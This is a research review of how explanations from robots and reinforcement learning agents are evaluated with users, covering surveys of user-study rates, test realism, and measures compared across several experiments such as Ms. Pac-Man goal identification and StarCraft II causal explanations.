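Theories of explanation are mostly about "why" questions, but these are a small part of what people want to ask a robot. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people. Participants watched short videos of robots doing housework, or read lists of what a robot had done while they were out. They then wrote down questions they would want the robot to be able to answer and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

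| Type of question | Share of questions | Mean importance |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | – |
| What the robot is able to do | 12.6% | – |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | – |
| Why the robot did something | 9.8% | 3.58 |
| The robot's beliefs, emotions or opinions | 6.2% | 3.53 |
| What could go wrong and how the robot would handle it | 6.1% | 4.01 |

The importance scores are estimates that allow for differences between participants and scenarios, and the table gives only the lowest two and the highest. "Why" questions ranked second to last in importance among 12 categories, and questions about the robot's mental states ranked last. Although the instructions asked for questions that require the robot to explain itself, only about a tenth began with "why" or something similar. Of these, 28% named an alternative, such as why the robot picked an orange and not some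 other fruit.

This result needs some qualification. No category scored below 3.5, so participants thought that "why" questions were fairly important too. Another 12% of the questions were about how the robot knew something or how it decided, and a robot could often answer those with beliefs and goals. Most of the scenarios also showed robots succeeding at their jobs, such as folding a T-shirt, which gives people little reason to ask why. Even so, a robot that can only explain its reasons would leave most of these questions unanswered.

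### Do theory-based explanations work better?

Thellman and de Graaf write that people prefer explanations that fit folk psychology. The experiments with the virtual cook, the firefighters and the diabetes robot don't really test this, because they compared explanations that cite beliefs with explanations that cite goals, and both kinds are folk-psychological. The results can help a designer choose between the two, but they can't show whether either is better than, say, a description of the robot's rules or sensor readings.

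The evidence for contrastive explanations is more direct but mixed. They led to more trust than full explanations in Winikoff's study, but they did not lead to better understanding in Omeiza and colleagues' study of self-driving cars. Explanations may well work better when they resemble human ones, but so far the evidence comes more from research on how people explain each other's behavior than from tests with robots. Kopecka and Such acknowledge a similar gap in their own study, since the explanations people expect may not be the ones they prefer or find most useful.

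### Can talk of beliefs mislead users?

A robot that talks about what it believes and wants may lead people to credit it with abilities it doesn't have. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by distracting it and moving a ball from under one cup to another. 19% attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots can't really form such beliefs about someone else's mental state because they don't have a working theory of mind. The participants who made this attribution were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation, so such mistakes may affect how people treat robots.

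Defenders of belief-and-desire language can reply that people attribute beliefs and desires to robots anyway. Anjomshoae and colleagues warn that users who get no explanation will make one up, and it may well be wrong. A robot that says "I didn't see you move the ball" uses the language of perception and belief to correct a false impression. On an instrumentalist reading of Dennett, it doesn't matter whether the robot really has beliefs, as long as describing it this way leads to good predictions.

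This reply is good when the belief corresponds to something in the robot's software that works roughly as a belief should. If a robot says it thinks the door is closed, people will expect it to update that belief when someone opens the door in front of it, so a robot that checks the door only once a minute will surprise them. The words need to lead people to expect the right behaviour, and a designer can test that without settling whether machines have minds.

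The reply is weaker for emotions. Kaptein argues that robots must be able to use emotion words in their explanations, but only four of Kopecka and Such's 1,800 expected explanations mentioned a feeling. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute survey in which 61% of people thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19% thought it acceptable. Respondents were less decided about a chatbot expressing beliefs and preferences, but they leaned against those too.

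Designers can often avoid the problem by leaving out the mental verb. "The refrigerator is empty" gives the same reason as "I believe the refrigerator is empty" but implies less about the robot's mind. The verb is worth keeping when the robot may be wrong, because "I think it's empty" lets the user know to check. Kopecka and Such suggest using less human-like explanations when people are likely to overestimate a robot, which may matter most for robots that look like people.

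## How often are explanations tested, and how realistic are the tests?

Between about a quarter and three fifths of papers on explainable agents include a user study, depending on which papers the reviewers looked at. Between a tenth and a fifth of XAI papers at the big machine learning conferences do. Suh and colleagues estimate the share at below 1% for XAI as a whole, but their search missed many of the studies they wanted to count. Most of the tests are very different from real use.

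### The counts

The two reviews of agents and robots used slightly different criteria. Anjomshoae and colleagues sorted 62 papers into those with a user study, those with a computational evaluation and those with neither. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues checked whether each of 22 robot papers proposes a way to evaluate its explanations, with or without users.

Four other counts cover reinforcement learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers 13 methods. Wells and Bednarz (2021), whose figures Suh and colleagues report, reviewed 25 papers. Two later reviews, both titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, cover 49 papers (2022) and 238 papers (2025).

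The last three counts cover XAI in general, where most systems don't pursue goals. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta and colleagues reviewed about 300 conference papers. Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, a large publication database. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences.

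| Review | Year | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anjomshoae and colleagues | 2019 | 62 on agents and robots | User study 59%, computational evaluation 9%, neither 32% |
| Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues | 2024 | 22 on robots | 11 propose a way to evaluate explanations (50%) |
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | 2020 | 13 methods for reinforcement learning | 5 tested for user satisfaction or usefulness (38%) |
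| Wells and Bednarz | 2021 | 25 on reinforcement learning | 8 with user testing (32%) |
| *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | 2022 | 49 on reinforcement learning | 12 with a user study (24%) |
| *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | 2025 | 238 on reinforcement learning | 55 with a user study (23%) |
| Nauta and colleagues | 2022 | About 300 on XAI | About one in five tested with users |
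| Suh and colleagues | 2025 | 18,254 on XAI | 128 tested with people (0.7%) |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 2026 | 617 on XAI | 11% with a user study |

The gap between 59% for agents and robots and 23% for reinforcement learning probably reflects who writes the papers. Anjomshoae and colleagues assign all their papers to four research areas, each about people interacting or collaborating with agents or robots, where studies with people are normal. Machine learning researchers more often support a new method by measuring its performance. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that these researchers run fewer user studies because such studies cost more and take longer. They add that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which they did not include.

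For reinforcement learning, the reported share of work with a user study falls from 38% to 23% over five years. This is weak evidence that testing has declined, because the first review covered so few methods that one more user study would have raised its figure by eight percentage points. In the two largest reviews, about one paper in four has a user study.

Papers without a user study may still test their explanations in other ways. Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 56% claim to evaluate faithfulness. In the 2019 review, the three shares add up to 100%, so a paper with both a user study and a computational evaluation must have been counted under only one of them. More than 9% of papers may therefore include a computational evaluation. The 32% with neither are more concerning, although some propose only a model or an architecture and may have had nothing to test yet.

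The robot review's figure of 50% depends on what counts as evaluating an explanation. Cruz and colleagues compared three ways to estimate a robot's chance of success, but Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues list that paper among the 11 that propose no way to evaluate explanations. This is defensible because the comparison shows whether the estimates agree, not whether the explanations are good, but another reviewer could just as reasonably have called it a computational evaluation. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues do accept the number of words in an explanation as a measure.

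The review gave higher scores to papers that include testing, which probably also raised the figure. If none of the seven papers excluded by the scoring evaluated its explanations, the share without the scoring would have been 11 of 29, or 38%, so the scoring added at most 12 percentage points.

The 11% from Moshkovitz and colleagues has a different weakness: it relies on a language model whose accuracy on the question about user studies is unclear. They checked 25 of the model's answers, chosen at random, by answering the same questions themselves, and agreed with 88% of them. Because the model was answering 20 different questions about the papers, they probably checked the one about user studies only once or twice.

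### Why "fewer than 1%" is too low

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian on two searches. The first searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "XAI", "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning", and returned 18,254 papers. The second narrowed these to 253 papers in which a word such as "human" or "user" comes just before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The researchers read these papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 (54%) included tests of explanations with people.

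Suh and colleagues then divided 128 by 18,254 to get 0.7%. This assumes that none of the 18,001 papers outside the second search had tested explanations with people, but they did not read those papers. The 0.7% is a minimum because the second search could have missed such tests. Its terms don't include "study", so an abstract that reports "a user study with 60 participants" would match only if it also contained one of the other phrases, and "user study" is probably the most common name for this kind of test.

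Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) covers 220 such papers published by July 2022. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, selected 97 core papers from five years. The totals depend heavily on search terms and selection rules, and none is a complete count.

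Dividing 607 by 18,254 gives 3.3%, but that is only a rough guide because the two numbers come from different searches. Suh and colleagues rightly point out that even a tenfold error would raise their own figure only to 7%, and nobody's count suggests that most XAI papers include a user study. A much better estimate would be easy to get. Reading a random sample of 300 of the 18,001 remaining papers would give the share with a user study to within about five percentage points.

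We also can't learn much about agents from this figure. A paper was counted among the 18,254 only if it used the term "XAI" or had a word like "explainable" next to "AI" or "machine learning", so a paper about "explainable robots" or "explanations for plans" could easily be missing.

The 54% is more informative than the 0.7%, because Suh and colleagues read the papers it is based on. The other 109 papers have phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in their titles or abstracts, but the researchers behind them had not tested their methods with people. Some argued that their method was explainable by design. Others had trained it on data from people, or compared its output with labels that people had written. Such a comparison can show that an explanation resembles a human one, but not that anyone understands it.

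The number of user studies has grown. *Unjustified Sample Sizes* covers 220 papers, including six from 2018, 46 from 2020 and 84 from 2021. XAI research also grew quickly over this period, so the share of papers with a user study may not have risen.

### How good are the tests?

Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed 62 papers and rated the presentation of results as good in 12, arguable in 23 and poor in 27. About 20 of the papers had no evaluation, which lowered the grades, but even among the other 42 or so, at most 12 presented their results well.

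Suh and colleagues found similar problems in the 128 XAI papers that tested explanations with people. Thirteen don't report how many participants there were, and three give only an approximate number. Many used college students, even where the intended users were pilots or doctors, and several had only two or three experts. Some studies simply asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable. Others asked them to choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one, such as one with grammatical errors.

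Pičulin and colleagues also found serious weaknesses in most of the 607 papers they analysed. The user studies are generally hard to reproduce, don't discuss their limitations, and don't compare the explanations with a baseline or with placebo explanations. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information, such as "the robot turned left because it chose the left turn".

Placebos matter because people may like being given any reason at all. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation satisfies users more than none, unless it is obviously false. If that is right, users in a study that compares a robot's explanations only with silence will usually prefer the explanations, even though a placebo might have satisfied them just as well. A stronger comparison would be with the simplest explanation designers could easily provide, such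 as a fixed sentence for each action.

People who use XAI methods in their work don't test them much either. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had done so in a recent project. Four had run a user study, and 15 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. Eight either had not evaluated whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

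### What makes a test realistic?

Anjomshoae and colleagues write that most of the papers they reviewed either lack an evaluation or have a user study with "relatively simple scenarios". They don't define "simple" or count the studies with simple scenarios, so readers can't tell from the review how many of the tests were realistic.

The later robot review gives a count only for the robot's environment. Eighteen of the 22 papers experiment only in simulation, three only in the real world, and one in both. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that simulation is common because space and hardware are often limited, and because the COVID-19 pandemic may have kept researchers out of their laboratories.

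Their tables also show that papers rarely both use a physical robot and evaluate their explanations. Of the four papers with real-world experiments, only Han and Yanco's paper on Replay-Project-Say proposes a way to evaluate its explanations. In Replay-Project-Say, a robot acts out what it did earlier. The paper on interpreting logs with a language model uses a real robot but proposes no such evaluation.

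A physical robot doesn't make a test realistic by itself. How closely a test resembles intended use depends on five things:

- **Task:** Participants do what users would do, such as driving or working alongside a robot, instead of watching or reading about it.
- **System:** The actual agent is running and produces the explanations itself.
- **Participants:** They are the people the agent is for, with the same knowledge and needs.
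- **Setting:** The test takes place where people would use the agent, with the usual noise, interruptions and time pressure.
- **Consequences:** Something that matters to the participants depends on whether they understand the agent.

Four studies show how differently tests can score on these dimensions.

*The impact of explanation design on user perception* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 270 people watched simulated videos of a self-driving car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. The car gave a rational explanation, an emotional one or none, and participants rated things such as trust and perceived risk.

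Participants in the online study in *HiBRIDGE* (2026) watched 14 clips, each under a minute long, of a robot talking to two people. The people in the clips had met the robot in person and imagined they were in a shopping mall, where it gave directions and made small talk. Participants answered six questions about the quality of the robot's explanations, and a later task tested whether they had learned its patterns of behaviour.

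In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang had 39 drivers use a driving simulator and measured how quickly they responded to hazards, how well they drove and what they thought of the information they received. In the fourth study, by Young and colleagues, a four-legged robot guided 12 people along a hallway.

In the table, 0 means little resemblance to intended use, 1 means some, and 2 means close resemblance. The scores are rough judgments, and someone else might change several by a point.

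| Study | Task | System | Participants | Setting | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving videos | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *HiBRIDGE*, online study | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang's driving simulator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Young and colleagues' guide robot | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*HiBRIDGE* scores higher than the driving videos for its system because its clips show a real robot. It scores 0 for the task because a mall visitor would talk to the robot rather than watch it talk to someone else. Wang's participants had to deal with hazards, as drivers do, but the hazards couldn't hurt them. The guide robot moved and spoke on its own, and people who misunderstood it might have bumped into something. But it followed a prepared route, and only two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired.

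Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a high score on one dimension can't make up for a low one on another. For example, testing a real guide robot could still lead to the wrong design if the only participants were sighted people in eye masks, because they don't behave like blind people.

Tests are least realistic in their consequences, which researchers often have good reason to leave out. Money can partly substitute for them. Fouilhé and colleagues had people plan a family's afternoon and paid a bonus for good plans, so participants had something to gain from understanding the explanations. Such bonuses cost little, and researchers could easily offer them in other online studies.

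#### Lay people and experts

How realistic the participants are depends on who will use the agent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the vast majority of explainable AI studies recruit non-experts. Many use crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, who may not behave as real users would. Recruiting non-experts is a serious problem when testing software that supports doctors or rescue teams, but less serious for household robots and self-driving cars, because most of their users will be lay people too.

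But even lay people differ in what they know. The same survey recommends that researchers measure and report participants' knowledge of the subject, of AI and of data analysis, instead of relying on self-ratings, and that they repeat studies with other groups of users. In the studies of virtual firefighters, for example, navy instructors and complete newcomers chose different explanations.

### The case for simple tests

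One advantage of artificial tests is control. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people explanations at four levels of correctness to test whether more correct explanations help people understand a model better. Varying correctness this way would be very hard with a working robot, whose explanations are as correct as its software makes them. Control also makes rare events easier to study. Researchers can show 270 people the same emergency stop on video, whereas on a real road no two stops are alike and most trips don't have one.

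Simple tests are also much cheaper. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) calls real-world evaluation important but hard, and reports that the user studies behind its findings took a lot of time. By contrast, *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes a three-day online study with 74 licensed drivers, for a payment of £3.80. Participants viewed a simulated self-driving car and the information it displayed. The researchers say that running studies online makes it easier to include people without technical expertise, who are often hard to get into a laboratory, and that the vehicles needed for a more direct test are not available.

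Researchers can save even more by simulating the participants. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) presents a program that runs synthetic user studies to narrow the choice of explanations before a full study. In three tasks, it accurately predicted which explanations real users would prefer. The approach is promising for early screening, but three tasks are few, and the explanations people prefer may not help them most.

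Safety is the strongest reason for using simple tests. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) used online driving simulations to study the effects of errors in a car's explanations, because testing wrong explanations on real roads could have put participants in danger. Ethics committees are also unlikely to approve a study that misleads people about why their car is braking in traffic.

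### What simple tests can miss

The main problem with this approach, described in the same work on explanation errors, is that participants said how much they would rely on the car, but people may act differently when they could be injured or lose money. Every study that predicts people's behavior from their statements has this problem. Making the simulation look better helps only a little, because participants still know that they are safe.

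In Wang's study, drivers preferred to get more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards. A video-based survey would have found the preference but missed the possible danger, because viewers have no hazards to respond to. Wang's study could detect it without putting anyone on a road. A test can therefore be useful without being fully realistic, as long as it includes the part of the task that the explanation might disrupt.

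*Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), which is about blind and low-vision passengers, points out that most driving simulators are mainly visual. They don't reproduce the sounds, movements and smells of a real journey well, and these matter a lot to someone who can't see the road. For such passengers, a simulator may leave out most of the information that an explanation should relate to.

Flaws in a study's design may also make explanations look better than they are. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* argues that design flaws in earlier studies of explainable machine learning in realistic settings generally led researchers to overestimate how useful the methods are in practice. The paper's own example is fraud detection in online shopping. Because this is a classification task, the finding may not carry over to robots,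 but it suggests that positive results from simplified tests deserve more suspicion than negative ones.

### Tests between the laboratory and real use

Wizard-of-Oz studies can provide much of the realism of testing an autonomous machine without most of the risk. In these studies, a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is running by itself. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* describes several versions for cars on public roads. One gives the passenger a steering wheel that isn't connected to anything. Another hides the driver behind a large screen, so that passengers can spend the trip as they would in a driverless vehicle.

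The setting and task in these studies are realistic, but the system is not. If a person drives the car, its software makes no decisions to explain, so someone has to write or select the explanations. Researchers can learn what passengers want to hear and when, but not whether a self-driving car could produce those explanations. On-road studies are also less predictable, so it is harder to compare two explanations under the same conditions.

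Explanations could also be tested in real self-driving vehicles. *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) reports eight studies in Germany, with 144 participants in total, using a six-seat autonomous shuttle and a modified Audi. The studies were about the experience of riding in such vehicles more broadly, but a similar set-up would work for testing explanations. German law required a safety operator on board, who in the Audi could take over by pressing a button. The operator makes the ride safer but a little less realistic, because passengers can see that someone is there to step in.

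Realistic tests may be even easier to run in factories, since many already have robots. Pro²Future's *Insights from HRI 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people assembled bicycles with a robot arm. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them to find out what they needed explained. A follow-up could have the robot give those explanations and measure whether people make fewer mistakes or finish sooner.

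A sensible plan for most projects is to compare many explanations in a simple test, then test the best two or three under more realistic conditions. The second test should also include an explanation that did badly in the first. If that explanation does well with the real system, the simple test was measuring the wrong thing, which researchers would not discover by retesting only the best explanations.

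## What do user studies measure, and do the measures agree?

User studies measure what people say about an explanation, what they can do with its help, or both. These measures often disagree. People may feel that they understand an agent when they predict its behaviour no better than by guessing, or they may predict it better without feeling that they understand it. Two tests of performance can also favour different explanations, so a study's findings depend a lot on what the researchers chose to measure.

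### What people say

Researchers usually collect opinions by having participants rate statements from 1 to 5. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed scales for satisfaction and trust that many later studies have used. The items on understanding and workload below come from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020).

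| Measure | Sample item | What a good score can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "This explanation of how the tool works has sufficient detail." | Whether the explanation is true |
| Trust | "The outputs of the tool are very predictable." | Whether the tool deserves trust |
| Perceived understanding | "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." | Whether the person has understood it correctly |
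| Workload | "How mentally demanding was understanding how this AI makes decisions?" | Whether more effort would have paid off |

The satisfaction scale has eight items. Hoffman and colleagues dropped a ninth, on whether the explanation contains irrelevant details, because many of the 35 people they showed it to at a research meeting found it confusing. Participants can therefore give credit for detail and completeness, but no item lets them mark down an explanation for saying too much. This gap matters for robots, which can easily list a dozen reasons for one action.

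Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong, whereas designers usually have to choose between two decent explanations.

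Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale is for people who have already used a system for some time, since someone who has read only one explanation can hardly know whether a robot is reliable. They recommend repeating it during a study because trust can collapse after a single strange error. They did not test this scale but argued that it should work because it overlaps with older ones. One item is about whether the tool works very quickly, which has little to do with trust. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, note that the questionnaire tends to include concepts other than trust.

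Researchers often report how consistently people answer the items of a scale. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), which combined the satisfaction scale with a different trust questionnaire, reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.73 for trust and 0.68 for distrust, where the maximum is 1. Such values show that answers to the items are related, but not that the items measure what the researchers intended. Trust and distrust answers had a correlation of -0.6, so distrust was not simply the opposite of trust.

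The deeper problem with all these scales is that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that opinions may depend heavily on who the participants are and how researchers word the questions. They still want researchers to collect them, because opinions may affect whether people adopt a system.

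### What people can do

Gyevnar and Towers describe several objective measures for agents that act over time. They illustrate these measures with a small computer game in which the agent controls a soldier who protects a villager from skeletons.

| Measure | Example question or task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will the soldier move? | Can be easy to guess, and shows little about long-term plans |
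| Subgoal | Is the soldier going to the bridge or to the skeletons' cave? | Researchers have no agreed way to identify the true subgoal |
| Goal | Is the soldier protecting the villager or only hunting skeletons? | Requires several agents trained for different goals |
| Change that would alter the action | What would have to be different for the soldier to go elsewhere? | The smallest such change can take a lot of computing to find |
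| Task score | How well do the soldier and a human-controlled villager do together? | A team can score well without any explanation |
| Time | How long does the person take? | Varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the explanation |

For teams, Gyevnar and Towers also suggest counting how often members get in each other's way, though such conflicts are hard to define.

Each of these tests limits what the explanation may contain. If a robot announces "I'm about to turn left", researchers can't test that explanation by asking people what the robot will do next, because they have already been told. Yet the announcement may be exactly what a passer-by needs. Similarly, researchers can't test an explanation by asking people what would have changed the action if the explanation already states it.

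Researchers can also observe whether people rely on a system. Stumpf and colleagues suggest having participants decide first, then showing them the system's recommendation and recording how often they switch to it when the two differ. They distinguish reliance from trust, because someone may follow advice for other reasons, such as being short of time.

Researchers don't always use the labels "subjective" and "objective" consistently. Qing and colleagues classify participants' predictions of an agent's actions as subjective because the data come from people. In this report they count as objective, because a prediction is right or wrong regardless of how the participant feels.

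Prediction tests also need a fair comparison. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a study in which experts predicted an agent's plan in a strategy game. In one question, they chose from eight plans for countering an enemy that was building heavy units. One group saw diagrams of causes and effects, while the control group could instead look back at earlier stages of the game. This is a demanding comparison, but a difference between the groups could come from either the diagrams or the missing history.

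Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one test of understanding. They cite earlier research in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or incorrect understanding of it.

### Identifying Ms. Pac-Man's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, put the goal test into practice. They trained four reinforcement learning agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

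- **Eat dots:** one point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** one point for each pill, and one for each ghost eaten while a pill's effect lasts.
- **Survive:** half a point for each time step without losing a life.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for each time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

One hundred people recruited online saw a game screen with an explanation of what one of the agents was doing, and chose its goal from the four. Everyone answered four questions for each of four explanation methods:

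- **Similar video:** a clip from the agent's training that starts in a similar situation.
- **Expected rewards:** a chart and a text about the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps.
- **Next action:** a sentence describing what the agent will do next.
- **Saliency map:** a picture highlighting what most influenced the next action.

After each set of questions, participants rated their confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal, and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

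| Method | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) | Ease (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time on average. With 400 answers per method, it would usually score between about 21% and 29%, so neither the next action nor the saliency map clearly did better than chance.

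Participants shown the expected rewards did better than chance mainly because of one goal. They were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life, but averaged about 30% for the other three goals. Only that agent expected negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign. Noticing the sign could help a developer look for a faulty reward, but it doesn't show that participants understood the agent's plans.

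Results for single goals can also reflect people's guessing habits. Someone who always chose "survive", for example, would identify every surviving agent and no others. With the next-action sentence, participants recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers when it was correct for only 100.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The video came first by both measures, but the other methods ranked in a different order. People rated the next-action sentence almost as helpful for understanding the goal as the video (3.50 against 3.56), but the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The expected rewards came second in accuracy and last in all three ratings.

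People's confidence in an answer was a useful guide to its accuracy with only some methods. With the video, accuracy rose from 31% when people were unconfident to 60% when they were very confident. With the next-action sentence, people were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers, but only about 28% of those were correct. Such overconfidence could do serious harm if a developer relied on these explanations to decide that an agent was safe to release.

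This test puts saliency maps and next-action sentences at a disadvantage because they describe a single decision, which several goals could explain. Ms. Pac-Man may move left to eat a dot, escape a ghost or run into one. If the question had been about the next action, the sentence would easily have done best, so the video isn't necessarily the best explanation in general. The results also show that people failed to notice when an explanation lacked the information they needed.

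The study had no group without explanations. This matters mainly for the ratings, because nobody knows how confident people would have been without an explanation, or with a meaningless one. Average accuracy is little affected, since each screen appeared with explanations of all four agents and so could not reveal the goal by itself. Towers and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey had no attention checks after the introduction, that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly.

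### Two strategy games

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite pattern when it tested explanations of an agent that plays StarCraft II, a game about building bases and armies. The program explains an action by following a chain of causes from the action to the agent's reward. For example, the agent builds supply depots instead of barracks because it needs more depots to destroy enemy units and buildings later. The researchers have to draw the diagram of causes by hand, and the program learns how strong each connection is.

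The researchers divided 120 people into four groups of 30. The first group saw clips of the game without explanations, the second received simpler explanations that named relevant variables, the third received standard causal explanations, and the fourth received more detailed causal explanations. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They earned two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction.

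| Explanation | Mean score (maximum 16) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Standard causal | 10.90 |

Madumal and colleagues found that standard causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation (p = 0.006) or relevant variables (p = 0.034). The gain was moderate, since someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. But participants given causal explanations did not rate their understanding of the agent or their trust in it significantly higher than the others did. Those two ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

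Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, found that two objective measures disagreed. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent has to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Their 124 participants, none of them computer science students, received saliency maps, bars showing the expected reward for each aim, both, or neither. At each decision point, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

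People who received both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who received neither (p = 0.005). The reward bars also helped some people find a flaw. The agent expected penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes hit friendly units at random during training. Only eight people noticed the flaw, and all of them had seen the bars.

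Predictions showed no such clear advantage. At three decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither the most. At one of these points, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. People without explanations could use that simple rule, while some with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

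Participants' descriptions may have improved partly because of how the explanations were worded. Participants earned a large part of the marks for saying that the agent maximises its score, and the researchers had introduced the reward bars as the agent's prediction of its future score. People could learn to say this without being able to apply it. But people can also predict well by using a simple rule that happens to work, so neither test is clearly the better measure of understanding. Anderson and colleagues used both tests, and the results of either one alone would have been misleading.

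### Predicting an AI and working with one

Predicting an agent's next move is usually a proxy task, since users rarely need to do it for its own sake. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from such a task carry over to real decisions. Their simulated AI judged whether a plate of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat. The experiment is a rare direct comparison of the two kinds of task, although its AI isn't an agent.

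In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 people made the decision themselves, most of them with a recommendation and an explanation from the AI. Each explanation was either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw both types.

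| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| People who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

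People's preferences reversed between the tasks. In the real task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists but caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The researchers' explanation is that the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, while people making their own decisions can skip an explanation that takes effort and simply accept the recommendation. They suspect that this happened with the ingredient lists. In a third experiment, which fits this idea, 11 people thought aloud while making the real decisions, and eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. Thinking aloud may have the same effect in robot studies that use it to find out what people want explained.

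The proxy task was still partly informative, because its ratings favoured the similar plates, which did help people catch mistakes. But the ratings wrongly predicted which explanation people would like when making decisions, and the accuracy scores didn't show that one would help more than the other. This evidence comes from only one pair of tasks. Still, someone assembling a bicycle with a robot arm is thinking about the bicycle, so the reason Buçinca and colleagues give should apply to robots too.

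### Comparison groups and placebos

Researchers need a group that receives no explanation to tell how much people would have worked out just by watching the agent. At four of the 14 decision points in Anderson and colleagues' game, at least three quarters of the people without explanations correctly predicted what the agent would do. Researchers who tested only those points could have reported excellent results for almost any explanation.

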